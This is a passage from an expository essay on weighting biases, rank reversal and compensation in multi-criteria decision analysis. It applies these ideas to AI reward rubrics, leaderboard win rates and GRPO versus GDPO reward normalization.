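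One mechanism might therefore explain splitting, asymmetry and equalizing, which makes the null result less reassuring. The null result rules out a widespread habit of giving broad criteria nearly equal weights, but it doesn't rule out a weaker tendency toward equal weights.

### Starting points

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the number one starts from, and many weighting methods supply that number. In SMART, participants give 10 points to the least important criterion and work upwards, whereas in swing weighting they work downwards from 100. Pöyhönen observed that people move away from either starting number in roughly even steps. Someone with four criteria might use 10, 20, 40 and 70 in SMART but 70, 80, 90 and 100 in swing weighting. The top criterion would then get 50% of the total weight in SMART, seven times as much as the bottom one, but 29% in swing weighting, only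 1.4 times as much as the bottom one.

Pöyhönen concludes that the numbers people give as weights mostly express a ranking, but an additive score uses them as exact ratios. Verbal scales seem to work no better. In one comparison, participants chose "strongly more important" about equally often on a scale where it stood for a ratio of 5 (22% of the time) and on one where it stood for 2.33 (18%). In *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022) also found that SMART and swing weighting led to different degrees of anchoring when students weighted criteria for choosing transport.

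The trade-off procedure has no starting score, but it needs a reference criterion to compare the others with. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (*Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, 2026) tested whether the choice of reference matters. They recruited 440 people online in six European countries and kept 336 after removing those who did not finish or gave unusable answers. Participants considered imaginary apartments that differed in rent (€600 to €1,500 a month), commute (5 to 15 kilometers) and distance to the shops (100 to 500 meters).

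For most participants, rent was the most important criterion. When rent is the reference, participants judge how far it would have to fall from €1,500 to match the benefit of cutting the commute from 15 kilometers to 5. Someone who starts at €1,500 and stops too soon states too small a rent cut, so commuting gets too little weight. When the reference is the least important criterion, such as distance to the shops, participants judge how far the commute would have to fall from 15 kilometers to match the benefit of living 100 meters from the shops instead of 500. Someone who stops too soon here treats a small cut in the commute as equal to the whole improvement in distance to the shops, so commuting gets too much weight.

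The average weights moved in the predicted directions:

| Criterion, in each participant's own order | Most important criterion as reference | Least important criterion as reference | Both references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 | 0.581 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 | 0.299 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 | 0.116 |

These shifts can change a ranking, even though they look small. The researchers generated 100 sets of five apartments, none of which was better than another on everything, and ranked each set with every participant's weights. The rankings from the two single references agreed at 0.69 on average, which corresponds to about one and a half of the ten possible pairs swapping places. On this scale, 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

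The last column of the table shows the proposed remedy, the best-worst tradeoff, which combines the answers from both references and picks the weights that contradict them least. Sun and colleagues conclude that this reduces anchoring, since most of the resulting weights lie between the two extremes. However, they calculated these weights from the same answers as the other two sets, so the method itself partly ensured a compromise. With only three criteria, it must also give the least important one exactly the weight it gets in the second column. The experiment is good evidence that the reference matters, but it can't show that the compromise is closer to what people want. The method also requires 2n − 3 answers for n criteria instead of n − 1, or 21 instead of 11 for twelve criteria.

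### Proxies and labels

A proxy is an indirect measure of something people care about, such as emissions in place of the illness they cause. Proxy bias is the tendency to give the proxy more weight than the thing it stands for. Marttunen and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment on pollution control by Fischer and colleagues, in which participants consistently gave too much weight to emissions compared with illness. To weight a proxy, people have to work out how strongly it affects the outcome, and they may not know enough to do so.

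A criterion's name may also affect its weight. In 124 profiles with both environmental and economic criteria, the environment had an average weight of 0.38 and economics 0.22, and 77% of the profiles gave the environment more. One explanation is that people find environmental goals more respectable and respond to the name instead of the size of the effect. But the weights may also be sincere, since few of the participants would have had to pay for the projects and analysts had often picked stakeholders who were worried about environmental damage.

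### Averages and true weights

Averaging the weights of many people might reduce the effect of such individual errors. The best support for this comes from *Does technique matter* (van Til, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues, 2014), a health study in which 60 Dutch and Canadian students weighted 14 criteria for deciding which medical innovations to pay for. Every student rated each criterion from 1 to 5 and also used one of four other techniques, with 15 students assigned to each technique.

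When individual students changed techniques, criteria moved by 6 to 8 places in their rankings. This can't be the average for all 14 criteria, because even reversing the whole ranking would move them by only seven places on average. It may describe the criteria that moved furthest. A student's two sets of weights had an average correlation of 0.43 to 0.66, depending on the second technique, while the group averages had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.97.

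Van Til and colleagues then combined the weights with performance scores from an earlier study to calculate an innovation's overall value. At the group level, the value was close to 46% of the maximum whichever technique the students used. For individual students who compared criteria in pairs, the value ranged from 38% to 59%. The researchers conclude that the choice of technique has little effect on group decisions but matters for individual ones.

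An additive score is linear in its weights, so averaging people's totals gives the same result as scoring with their average weights. Averaging cancels out errors in opposite directions, but not errors that most people share. If nearly every resident gives a criterion more weight because it has more parts, asking a thousand residents makes the estimate of its average weight more precise but still too high.

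Averaging may also explain the stable group totals. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that averages across many people tend to approach equal weights. Fourteen equal weights would be 0.071 each, and the group averages in the health study ranged from 0.044 to 0.118. Weights this flat give a total fairly close to a plain average of the scores, whatever technique produced them. The health study also didn't test whether the technique would change the ranking of competing innovations, which is what a committee with a limited budget needs to know.

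Averaging a group's weights can even produce weights that no member holds. If half of the group gives safety 0.9 and helpfulness 0.1, and the other half does the opposite, the average is 0.5 for each. A model trained on that average would follow a trade-off that every member rejects.

A more basic problem for this whole field is that researchers have no true weights to measure errors against, as van Til and colleagues acknowledge. People may not have fixed weights before an analyst asks, and may work them out as they answer. In the health study, three of the techniques produced more equal weights when students used them second. The researchers interpret this as anchoring on the earlier answers, though they also suggest that the students were still forming their preferences.

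The objection is stronger against some findings than others. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, define a cognitive bias as a systematic departure from the answer that a formal rule gives. Such rules exist for splitting and for ranges. The weights of a criterion's parts should add up to the weight of the whole, and a range five times as wide should get five times the relative weight if each unit is worth the same. Someone who breaks either rule has contradicted themselves, whatever their true weights are. No such rule applies to the 71% figure for asymmetry or to the gap between environmental and economic weights, so either bias or sincere preferences could explain them.

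Training people until their weights add up makes the weights consistent, but it doesn't prove that they reflect what those people value.

### Ten style items and one safety item

Suppose a rubric has ten items on style and one on safety, and its author weights them side by side, giving each from 1 to 5 points. This can cause splitting, where a concern gets more total weight because it is divided into more items. A point for clear headings and another for short paragraphs each seem reasonable separately, and the author may never notice how much weight the ten style items have together.

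The scale makes this worse even if the author has no bias. Marttunen and colleagues cite a calculation showing that on AHP's scale of 1 to 9, no criterion can get more than 75% of the weight when there are four criteria, or 50% when there are ten. The rubric has a similar limit. If safety gets 5 points and each of ten style items gets 1, safety has 5/15, or a third, of the total. A response that fails on safety but passes everything else then earns at least 0.67, while a safe response that fails every style item earns at most 0.33. An author who thinks safety matters as much as all the style items combined can't express that on this scale.

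Large sets of criteria had similar effects in the real cases. In trees with more than 15 narrow criteria, the highest weight averaged 0.18, compared with 0.40 in trees with five or fewer. In three cases with 17 to 27 criteria, the five to eight lowest weights together equaled the highest. Some of this is unavoidable because the weights have to add up to 1, but a handful of trivial criteria can together outweigh the most important one.

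The comparison with rubrics has limits. Ten style items may describe ten separate faults that together deserve a large weight. Range insensitivity is also less of a worry, since the range of a pass-or-fail item is fixed. Proxy bias may be the closer parallel. "Includes a safety warning" is easy for a judge to check, but it is only a proxy for the reader's safety, and a rubric's author could easily give it the weight that preventing harm deserves.

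None of the experiments described above tested language models or annotators who write rubrics. A model that learned from human writing might also give most items similar points, but that is a guess. Developers could check this more easily than psychologists can check people. They could ask the model to weight a rubric with style as a single item, ask it to weight the ten-item version in a fresh conversation, and compare the total weight on style. The second conversation wouldn't contain the first answer, so the order effect that van Til and colleagues found in students wouldn't interfere. The same comparison would work with annotators if different people saw each version.

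### Remedies

Showing people the ranges has the most direct experimental support. Marttunen and colleagues cite two experiments in which it reduced range insensitivity. Pöyhönen reports a comparison in which adding the ranges to AHP questions made no clear difference, partly because of the experiment's design. For a rubric, showing the range means describing a response that just fails the item and one that passes before anyone assigns points.

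The advice on hierarchies is contradictory. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend hierarchical weighting to reduce both splitting and equalizing, and the experiment with 146 students supports them on equalizing. But Marttunen and colleagues found asymmetry in hierarchical weighting. They suggest that flat weighting should in theory be less prone to it, but too few published cases used flat weighting for them to compare the two. For the rubric with eleven items, the author could weight safety against style as a whole, then divide the style points among the ten style items. This would at least force the author to consider the main trade-off.

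Balanced trees, with a similar number of criteria in each branch, would avoid the conflict. Hämäläinen and Alaja recommend them, which makes sense if people divide weight by counting criteria. But balance can be artificial if it comes from inventing nine more safety items to match the ten on style. Merging the style items would work as well. Marttunen and colleagues suggest trying to simplify any tree with more than 15 criteria, a threshold they base on their cases and experience as analysts rather than on a test.

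Training has had mixed results. Nearly all the lake residents still showed the splitting bias after training. Pöyhönen found that learning about the method reduced the biases, but those results are preliminary and come from small groups. Weights can also be corrected afterwards. Jacobi and Hobbs estimate how far each person failed to adjust and then undo the effect, but the corrected weights are only as reliable as the assumption that people start from equal shares.

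Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend avoiding proxies where possible. Otherwise, they recommend modeling how the proxy affects the real goal and asking people to weight the goal. This would remove the guesswork that seems to cause the bias, but it requires a good model, and for many rubric items nobody knows how much a pass reduces actual harm.

Analysts also recommend asking for the same weights in more than one way and discussing any contradictions with the person who gave them. This can expose an error without settling which answer is right. Rubric authors can do a similar check by adding up the points for each broad concern, calculating the reward for a response that fails only on safety, and asking whether they would accept that response.

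## Rank reversal when options are added or removed

Rank reversal is a change in the order of two options caused by adding, removing or changing a third. It can affect how developers rank two AI responses even if they know exactly how much they value each criterion. Suppose a committee's method ranks drug A above drug B. The committee then learns of drug C, which is worse than both, and when C is included the method ranks B above A, although nothing about A or B has changed.

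Rank reversal caused by adding or removing options violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the order of two options shouldn't depend on which other options are available. Salo, Olander and Raivio (2026), in *How Can Multi‐Criteria Portfolio Decision Analysis Help Mitigate Mis/Disinformation?*, treat this principle as an axiom of rational decision-making and recommend methods that satisfy it. Many popular methods violate it, and Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, note reports of reversals in the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), some weighted sums, outranking methods and several others.

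### Belton and Gear's example

The dispute began in 1983, when Belton and Gear published *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*. In AHP, which Thomas Saaty invented, participants compare both criteria and options in pairs, and analysts turn these judgments into scores. In the original version, analysts divide each option's score on a criterion by the sum of all the options' scores on it, so the scores on each criterion add up to 1.

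Belton and Gear used three options and three criteria with equal weights. These are the scores before the division, as Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) reproduce them in *Discussion for the Belton-Gear Normalization of Analytic Hierarchy Process*:

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | 11 | 11 | 18 |

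A's final score is (1/11 + 9/11 + 8/18)/3, or 0.45. B gets (9/11 + 1/11 + 9/18)/3, or 0.47, and C gets 0.08, so B ranks first.

Adding option D, an exact copy of B, raises the totals to 20, 12 and 27. A's score becomes (1/20 + 9/12 + 8/27)/3, or 0.37, while B and D get 0.29 each and C gets 0.06. A now ranks first, although no judgment about A or B has changed.

Each criterion's total determines how much a point on it is worth. Before the copy of B was added, a point on either of the first two criteria was worth 1/11. A's eight-point lead on criterion 2 therefore canceled B's eight-point lead on criterion 1, and B won because of its one extra point on criterion 3. The copy of B is strong on criterion 1 and weak on criterion 2, so it nearly doubles the first total and barely changes the second. A point on criterion 2 is then worth 1.67 times as much as a point on criterion 1. The stated weights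 are still equal, but the exchange rate between the criteria has changed, just as it did when the developers stretched the scales for P, Q and R.

Peng and colleagues object that the example needs a judgment of 9/8, which AHP's scale of whole numbers from 1 to 9 and their reciprocals doesn't allow. They rework it with permitted judgments. In one version, A and B tie at 0.46, and A leads by 0.37 to 0.28 after the copy is added. They don't count this as a reversal, but adding the copy still breaks the tie in favor of A, the option the copy doesn't resemble. In another version, B leads narrowly before the copy is added and A leads clearly afterwards, so the reversal remains.

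A new option can also change the ranking without being a copy of an existing one. Schoner (1991), in *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP*, starts with two options, A and B, that tie at 0.5. He adds a third that is worse than B on one criterion and equal to it on the other. A then leads B by 23/60 to 21/60.

### Is a reversal an error?

Saaty responded by questioning the principle. In *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, he argues that people construct an order rather than find it in the objects themselves. People without enough experience to have fixed standards have to judge options against each other, so one more restaurant may change what a novice diner expects from all of them. Saaty supports this with cases in which a new option seems to change the order for good reason.

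In one example, a woman choosing between two hats prefers A to B. She then learns that the shop has a second copy of A, and she buys B because she doesn't want to meet someone in the same hat. In another, Susan is better than Jack at everything except computer skills, which the company badly needs, so it values Jack more. The company then takes on John, a weaker employee than Jack who can also work with computers, and from then on it values Susan more than Jack. Shops rely on a third effect, in which a $300 product looks expensive beside a $150 one but looks like good value once a similar $1,000 product is on the shelf.

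Schoner accepts that a reversal is justified when the new option provides information. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a traveler in an unfamiliar restaurant orders steak because he doubts that the cook can manage salmon. When the waiter mentions that frogs' legs are available, the traveler decides that the cook must be good and switches to salmon. If the frogs' legs then run out, he still wants the salmon. Schoner treats it as characteristic of a justified reversal that the order stays changed after the new option is gone. In Belton and Gear's example, by contrast, B returns to first place as soon as the copy is deleted.

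The hat example is a problem for this test. If another customer bought the second copy of A, the woman could reasonably go back to preferring A. But she would do so because A was rare again, and she cares about rarity. In his own calculation, Saaty treats the change in rarity as a changed judgment. The two hats are equally rare at first, and B is six times as rare as A once the copy appears. A method with fixed scales would also put B first if rarity were one of its criteria, which is how Schoner says analysts should deal with scarcity.

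The example of Jack and Susan supports Saaty better, because the value of one person's skills depends on who else works there. A separate score for each employee can't represent that. The company could instead compare whole teams, such as Jack and John against Susan and John. The reversal makes sense only because John was hired. If he had applied and been turned down, the company would still be short of computer skills, yet adding him to the list of candidates could change an AHP ranking in the same way.

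The example of the $1,000 product shows how people behave. Schoner makes a similar point about Kahneman and Tversky, whose experiments showed that the wording of a choice changed people's answers. They meant their findings as a warning about intuition, not as a standard for good decisions.

Schoner also gives an example where a reversal is hard to defend. Someone rates summer activities on enjoyment and on benefit to the heart, and tennis ranks above golf. They then consider hiking, which they rate the same as tennis on both. AHP may now rank golf first, even though they would rather play tennis or go hiking. A rule against adding copies of an option wouldn't prevent this, because hiking and tennis are different activities.

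Mazurek and Calvo take a middle position, arguing that a reversal doesn't by itself prove a flaw. Saaty's cases show that preferences can depend on the set of options, but not that dividing scores by their total captures that dependence. The arithmetic is the same for hats, where copies matter, and for vaccines, where a second supplier of the same vaccine is no reason to switch to a different one.

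### Fixed scales

An additive score can't produce a rank reversal if its scales and weights stay fixed. The difference between two options is

V(A) − V(B) = Σ wᵢ[vᵢ(aᵢ) − vᵢ(bᵢ)]

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two options' levels on criterion i. The formula doesn't include a third option, so adding or removing one doesn't change the difference. Saaty agrees that the order can't change in AHP's absolute measurement mode, in which analysts rate each option against a standard such as "excellent" or "poor".

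Schoner sees a problem in having both modes. If an admissions committee rates applicants against standards, new applications on Tuesday won't change the order of Monday's applicants, but they might if the committee compares applicants with each other. Whether a student gets a place could therefore depend on which mode the committee chose.

Weighted sums lose this protection when analysts set the ends of each scale at the worst and best options in the set. Consider two new responses with equal weights on helpfulness and safety. A scores 80 on helpfulness and 50 on safety, and B scores 60 and 80. A third response is worse than both, but its scores vary:

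| Third response (helpfulness, safety) | Scales | Safety points that one point of helpfulness buys | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Fixed, 0 to 100 | 1 | 65 | 70 |
| (50, 40) | Worst to best in the set | 1.33 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| (60, 0) | Worst to best in the set | 4 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

A is 20 points more helpful and B is 30 points safer, so A wins whenever a point of helpfulness counts for more than 1.5 points of safety. The terrible response that scores 0 on safety, which nobody would choose, stretches the safety range from 40 points to 80, so B's lead on safety counts for less. It also narrows the helpfulness range from 30 points to 20, so A's lead on helpfulness counts for more. Together, these changes make A win, even though it is less safe than B.

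Wang and Luo (2009), in *On rank reversal in decision analysis*, found rank reversals in a method called simple additive weighting. These reversals are possible because the method, according to Mazurek and Calvo, rescales scores using the full set of options.

Dividing by the best score on each criterion, instead of by the total, partly fixes this. Belton and Gear proposed this method, and Saaty later adopted a version called the ideal mode. In the 1983 example, the best score on every criterion is 9, so B leads A by 0.70 to 0.67 with or without the copy. But a new option can still reverse the ranking if it raises the best score on a criterion. If a fourth option scored 12, 1 and 1, A would lead B by 0.66 to 0.62, and the new option would rank third with 0.41.

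To prevent this, the weights have to change whenever the scales do. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (Wedley and Wijnmalen, 2004) gives an example in which A1 scores 0.477 and A2 scores 0.523. Adding a third option and dividing by the new totals reverses their order, with A1 at 0.346 and A2 at 0.321. The paper shows two ways to preserve the order. One is to score the third option in the original units, which leaves the scores of A1 and A2 unchanged. The other is to use the new totals but raise each criterion's weight in proportion to the growth of its total. The scores then become 0.283 and 0.311, and A2 is still 1.096 times as good as A1.

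Belton and Gear also revised their method so that weights adjust when the best score changes. Peng and colleagues claim that the revised method still reverses rankings. They start with equal weights for option A alone, add B and then C, and find B ahead of A. When they start with equal weights for B alone and add A and then C, they find A ahead of B. But adding C doesn't change the ratio between A and B in either sequence. The rankings differ because the two sequences start from different value judgments. Equal weights mean that A's levels on the three criteria are equally valuable in the first sequence, and that B's levels are equally valuable in the second.

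Removing a criterion can cause a similar reversal. In the same example from Wedley and Wijnmalen, A1 and A2 are equally good on one narrow criterion. If the analysts drop it and share its weight among the other criteria in its branch, A1 overtakes A2 by 0.51 to 0.49. If they instead share the weight among all the remaining criteria in proportion to their weights, the order can't change, because every difference between options grows by the same factor. A developer who drops a rubric item that every response passes should therefore not redistribute its points only within that item's category.

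### Rankings built from pairs

Outranking methods, which compare options in pairs, can also produce rank reversals. In *Ranking Irregularities When Evaluating Alternatives by Using Some ELECTRE Methods*, Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008) tested two of these methods, ELECTRE II and ELECTRE III. They used each method to find the best option in a problem, replaced one of the other options with a worse one chosen at random, and ran the method again with all other data unchanged. Sometimes a different option came first. Both methods also failed two further tests, which checked whether rankings of smaller parts of a problem contradicted each other or the ranking of the whole.

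Wang and Triantaphyllou call the rates of all three irregularities "rather significant" in both randomly generated problems and the real cases they examined. The rates from random problems are hard to apply to a particular decision because they depend on how close together the options tend to be.

Figueira and Roy (2009) replied that the tests had identified some limitations, but that ELECTRE results require a different philosophy of interpretation. The structure of the methods makes this position plausible. With fixed thresholds, the claim that A is at least as good as B depends only on A and B. A second step uses all these claims to rank the options, even those that the claims leave incomparable. A new option can therefore change how the old ones rank without changing any claim about them. Analysts can see this by checking the claims behind a ranking, but the criticism still matters to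 anyone who simply picks the top option.

Leaderboards that rank language models by win rate have a similar second step. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University, used to rank models by the share of other models each one beat on a test, averaged across tests. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* that removing a low-ranked model from HELM can change which model ranks first.

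A small example shows how. Suppose model X beats model Y on three tests out of five. With only these two on the leaderboard, X has an average win rate of 0.6 and Y has 0.4. Model Z then joins. It comes last on the three tests that X wins, and it finishes between Y and X on the other two:

| Model | Three tests that X wins | Two tests that Y wins | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
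| Y | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Z | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Adding Z, which finishes last, puts Y in the lead. X was already losing to everyone on the last two tests, so Z doesn't lower its win rate there, but Y now gets credit for beating Z on the three tests where Y loses to X. An average win rate is a rescaled Borda count, a voting rule that gives each candidate a point for every rival it beats. Wang and Luo found rank reversals in that family of methods too.

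Z could easily be a weaker version of Y. In that case a developer could improve its best model's position by also entering a worse one, whereas in Belton and Gear's example adding a copy lowered the original's rank. An average of raw test scores would avoid both effects if the benchmark's developers fix the scales in advance. A company comparing candidate models before a release should check for the same problem, because a candidate that nobody would release could otherwise determine which of the two serious ones ranks higher.

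### Sum first or normalize first

In training, the set of options is the group of responses the model writes to one prompt. GRPO adds up each response's weighted rewards and then normalizes all the totals in the group in the same way, so the order of the responses can't change.

In January 2026, researchers at NVIDIA proposed doing these steps the other way around. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalize each reward separately within the group and then add the results:

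Aⱼ = Σ wᵢ(rᵢⱼ − meanᵢ) / standard deviationᵢ

Here rᵢⱼ is response j's score on reward i, and the mean and standard deviation are of reward i's scores within the group. GDPO then rescales the sums across the whole training batch, which doesn't change the order of responses within a group.

Liu and colleagues made the change because GRPO discards information. Suppose a group has two responses, each can pass or fail two checks, and the first response fails both. GRPO gives the responses −0.71 and +0.71 whether the second passes one check or both. GDPO gives the same numbers if the second passes one check, but −1.41 and +1.41 if it passes both, so a response that passes both checks has a larger effect on training.

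Another of their examples doesn't work. Two of three responses pass only the first check, and the third passes only the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would not. But with equal weights GDPO also gives them zero, because each response's two normalized rewards are equal and opposite.

#### GDPO's results

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained small models to call software tools in a required format. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached an average accuracy of 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and a correct-formatting rate of 80.7%, compared with 76.3%. The gains were smaller with a 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 percentage points for accuracy and 0.6 for formatting. All figures are averages over five training runs.

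For mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four, so the abstract's claim that it "consistently outperforms GRPO" slightly overstates the accuracy results. The largest accuracy gain over GRPO was on AIME, a difficult competition, where the smallest model got 29.4% right after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. Before training, that model got 29.8% right, but 91.5% of its responses were too long, compared with 6.5% after GDPO.

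In programming, with rewards for passing tests and for short correct code, GDPO passed more tests on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods passed about equally many tests, but GDPO's code had fewer bugs and was less often too long.

Part of the gain in tool calling may come from a change in effective weights. The formatting reward ran from 0 to 1 and the correctness reward from −3 to 3, so in a plain sum correctness could vary six times as much. Normalizing each reward increases the relative weight of formatting, as would giving formatting a larger fixed weight. This difference in range can't explain the mathematics results, where both rewards were 0 or 1.

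Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler change, in which GRPO subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This preserves the order too, but in the tool-calling experiment, none of the trained model's output had the correct format.

#### A reversal inside the group

Normalizing each reward separately can reverse the order of two responses. The following figures are not from Liu and colleagues. They apply the two formulas to the responses A (80, 50) and B (60, 80), with a weight of 1 on each reward:

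| Third response in the group | Method | A | B | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 40) | GRPO | 0.46 | 0.93 | −1.39 |
| (50, 40) | GDPO | 0.94 | 1.11 | −2.05 |
| (60, 0) | GRPO | 0.56 | 0.84 | −1.40 |
| (60, 0) | GDPO | 1.62 | 0.40 | −2.02 |

GRPO favors B in both groups. GDPO favors B in the first group, but in the second it pushes the model toward A four times as strongly as toward B. The cause is the same as with the stretched scales. Under GDPO, the number of safety points needed to offset one point of helpfulness is the standard deviation of safety divided by that of helpfulness. This ratio is 1.36 in the first group and 3.5 in the second, and A overtakes B when it exceeds 1.5. One very unsafe response raises the standard deviation of safety, so the safety differences among the other responses count for less.

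Conversely, if all the responses score between 88 and 90 on safety, GDPO magnifies those small differences, even if they are only noise from the judge.

Pass-or-fail rewards don't prevent reversals. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a mathematics problem, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and the weights are 1 for correctness and 0.5 for length. Eight answers are correct, and 15 are short enough. The one long answer is correct. With these weights, it earns 1 and a short wrong answer earns 0.5. GDPO gives them −0.94 and −0.87, so it discourages the correct answer slightly more than the wrong one. This happens because the long answer is the only one to fail on length, which puts its length score almost four standard deviations below the average. If half the answers had been too long, the long correct answer would have received +0.5 and a short wrong one −0.5.

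Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) discuss a related effect in *BalCapRL*, but as a benefit. They trained models at Apple to describe images, with separate rewards for accuracy, completeness and good writing. They prove that GRPO can't distinguish between two responses with the same total reward, whereas normalizing each reward separately can. They report that separate normalization improved on ordinary GRPO in their experiments.

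Separating responses with equal totals is an advantage only if the developers don't mean their weights as exchange rates. If they do, and the weights are equal, responses that score (80, 50) and (50, 80) are equally good by the developers' own standard, and GRPO is right to treat them alike. GDPO prefers whichever is better on the reward that happens to vary less in that group. The same property lets GDPO rank a response with a lower total above one with a higher total.

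These reversals would also fail Schoner's test. The developers learn nothing about the value of safety from a terrible response, and the exchange rate moves back when the next group lacks one. Saaty's defense of relative comparison is more relevant if the developers have no exchange rate in mind. A correctness score from −3 to 3 and a formatting score of 0 or 1 have no natural common unit, and the developers may simply want both to influence training. GDPO's results suggest that it often achieves this, and that any reversals didn't outweigh the benefits on the tasks tested. But none of those tasks measured whether a model became less safe in exchange for being more helpful.

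Developers who want stable exchange rates could use Wedley and Wijnmalen's first remedy, which is to keep the units fixed. They would measure each reward's standard deviation once, on a large sample of responses to many prompts, and divide the reward by that number in every group. The rewards would then be on comparable scales, and a bad response couldn't reverse the order of two others. But the measured spreads would go out of date as the model improved, and each time the developers updated them, they would have to adjust the weights to keep the same exchange rates.

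## Compensation between values

Fixing the scales and weights keeps the exchange rate steady, but P still beats Q because its gains in helpfulness and accuracy more than offset its loss of safety. Analysts call it compensation when good scores offset a bad one. Some developers may object to compensation at any exchange rate.

### Full, partial and no compensation

Compensation is full when a large enough gain on one criterion can make up for any loss on another, at a constant rate. An additive score with linear scales works this way. Compensation is partial when the same loss takes a larger gain to offset as the score gets worse, or when gains stop helping beyond some point. There is no compensation when no gain on other criteria can make up for the loss.

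Langhans and Lienert (2016), in *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, give an example from river ecology. Suppose the fish in a river are in a very bad state and the small animals on the riverbed are in a very good one. With equal weights, an additive score rates the river's biodiversity as medium. Taking the minimum of the two scores rates it as very bad. Multiplicative aggregation falls in between. For two criteria, it works out as

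V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + k w₁w₂v₁v₂

When k is positive, the last term is a bonus for doing well on both criteria. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, both weights are 0.25 and k is 8. A river that scores 0 for fish and 1 for riverbed animals gets 0.25, while a river that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.375. An additive score with equal weights would give both rivers 0.5.

Preferential independence means that the trade-off between two criteria doesn't depend on the level of a third. Additive scores assume it, but it can easily fail for language models. Accuracy improves most answers, but it makes an answer about how to poison someone worse. No choice of weights can represent that preference, and neither can a minimum or a multiplicative score, since none of them lowers a response's score for being more accurate. Preferential independence is therefore separate from compensation, and developers whose preferences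 meet the condition may still refuse to let helpfulness make up for a serious loss of safety.

### The argument against full compensation

The argument assumes that gains of a different kind can't make up for some losses, and that in an additive score, a large enough gain makes up for any finite loss. If both assumptions are true, an additive score misrepresents the values of anyone who thinks some losses can't be made up for in this way.

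In an additive score, gains on other criteria can't always make up for a loss, because most scales have a maximum. With the weights used for P, Q and R, 40 points of helpfulness make up for a fall in safety from 100 to 0. If safety had a weight of 0.6, that fall would take 60 points off the total, and the other criteria could contribute at most 40. They could still make up for a fall from 100 to 40. The high weight would also make small differences in safety matter more, since one point of safety would be worth 2.4 points of helpfulness even between two very safe responses.

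The premise about losses could refer to any loss on a criterion such as safety, or only to losses that take the score below an acceptable level.

### Antidepressants and a placebo

Menzies, Saint-Hilary and Mozgunov (2022), in *A comparison of various aggregation functions in multi-criteria decision analysis*, examined the problem in medicine. An additive score can recommend a drug with no benefit, or with an extreme risk, if the drug does well enough on everything else. They applied four formulas to a trial of two antidepressants and a placebo:

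| Share of patients with | Venlafaxine | Fluoxetine | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large improvement in depression | 53% | 45% | 37% |
| Nausea | 40% | 22% | 8% |
| Insomnia | 22% | 15% | 14% |
| Anxiety | 10% | 7% | 1% |

Scores for improvement run from 0 (20% of patients improve) to 1 (80% improve), and scores for each side effect run from 0 (50% of patients have it) to 1 (none do). With equal weights, the weighted sum of the average scores is 0.71 for the placebo, 0.64 for fluoxetine and 0.52 for venlafaxine. The weighted geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, narrows the placebo's lead over fluoxetine, giving them 0.64 and 0.62.

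Because the trial was small, Menzies and colleagues calculated the probability that one treatment was really better than another, and recommended a treatment only if this exceeded 80%. The probability that fluoxetine was better than the placebo was 7.2% with the additive score, 37.0% with the geometric mean, and 47.3% with the Scale Loss Score, which is the sum of (1/vᵢ) to the power wᵢ, with lower totals being better. The placebo was therefore recommended under the additive score, and neither treatment was recommended under the other two formulas.

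Limiting compensation helped the option with more side effects here, because the worst score in the comparison was the placebo's score for improvement. The result went the other way when the worst score was for a side effect. When improvement had a weight of 0.58, venlafaxine's chance of being better than fluoxetine fell from 48.0% with the additive score to 36.6% with the Scale Loss Score, because so many patients had nausea. These formulas penalize the lowest scores on any criterion, so as AI rewards they would penalize both dangerous responses and harmless ones that help nobody.

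The weights also helped the placebo win. Three of the four criteria were side effects, so equal weighting put 75% of the total weight on harm. With a weight of 0.58 on improvement, even the additive score gave fluoxetine a 66.9% chance of being better than the placebo. The geometric mean gave it an 80.4% chance, just enough for a recommendation.

The geometric mean needs a scale with a meaningful zero. If the scale for improvement started at 0% of patients instead of 20%, the placebo's score on it would rise from 0.28 to 0.46, and its overall lead over fluoxetine would grow from 0.02 to 0.06. Even adding a constant to every score on a criterion can change a geometric ranking, though it leaves an additive one unchanged.

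Menzies and colleagues also simulated trials for 729 pairs of treatments and concluded that the geometric mean and the Scale Loss Score gave more intuitive recommendations than the additive score in most scenarios. But they started from the principle that nobody wants a treatment with extremely low benefit or extremely high risk, so the result is mainly useful to people who agree with that principle.

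### Weak and strong sustainability

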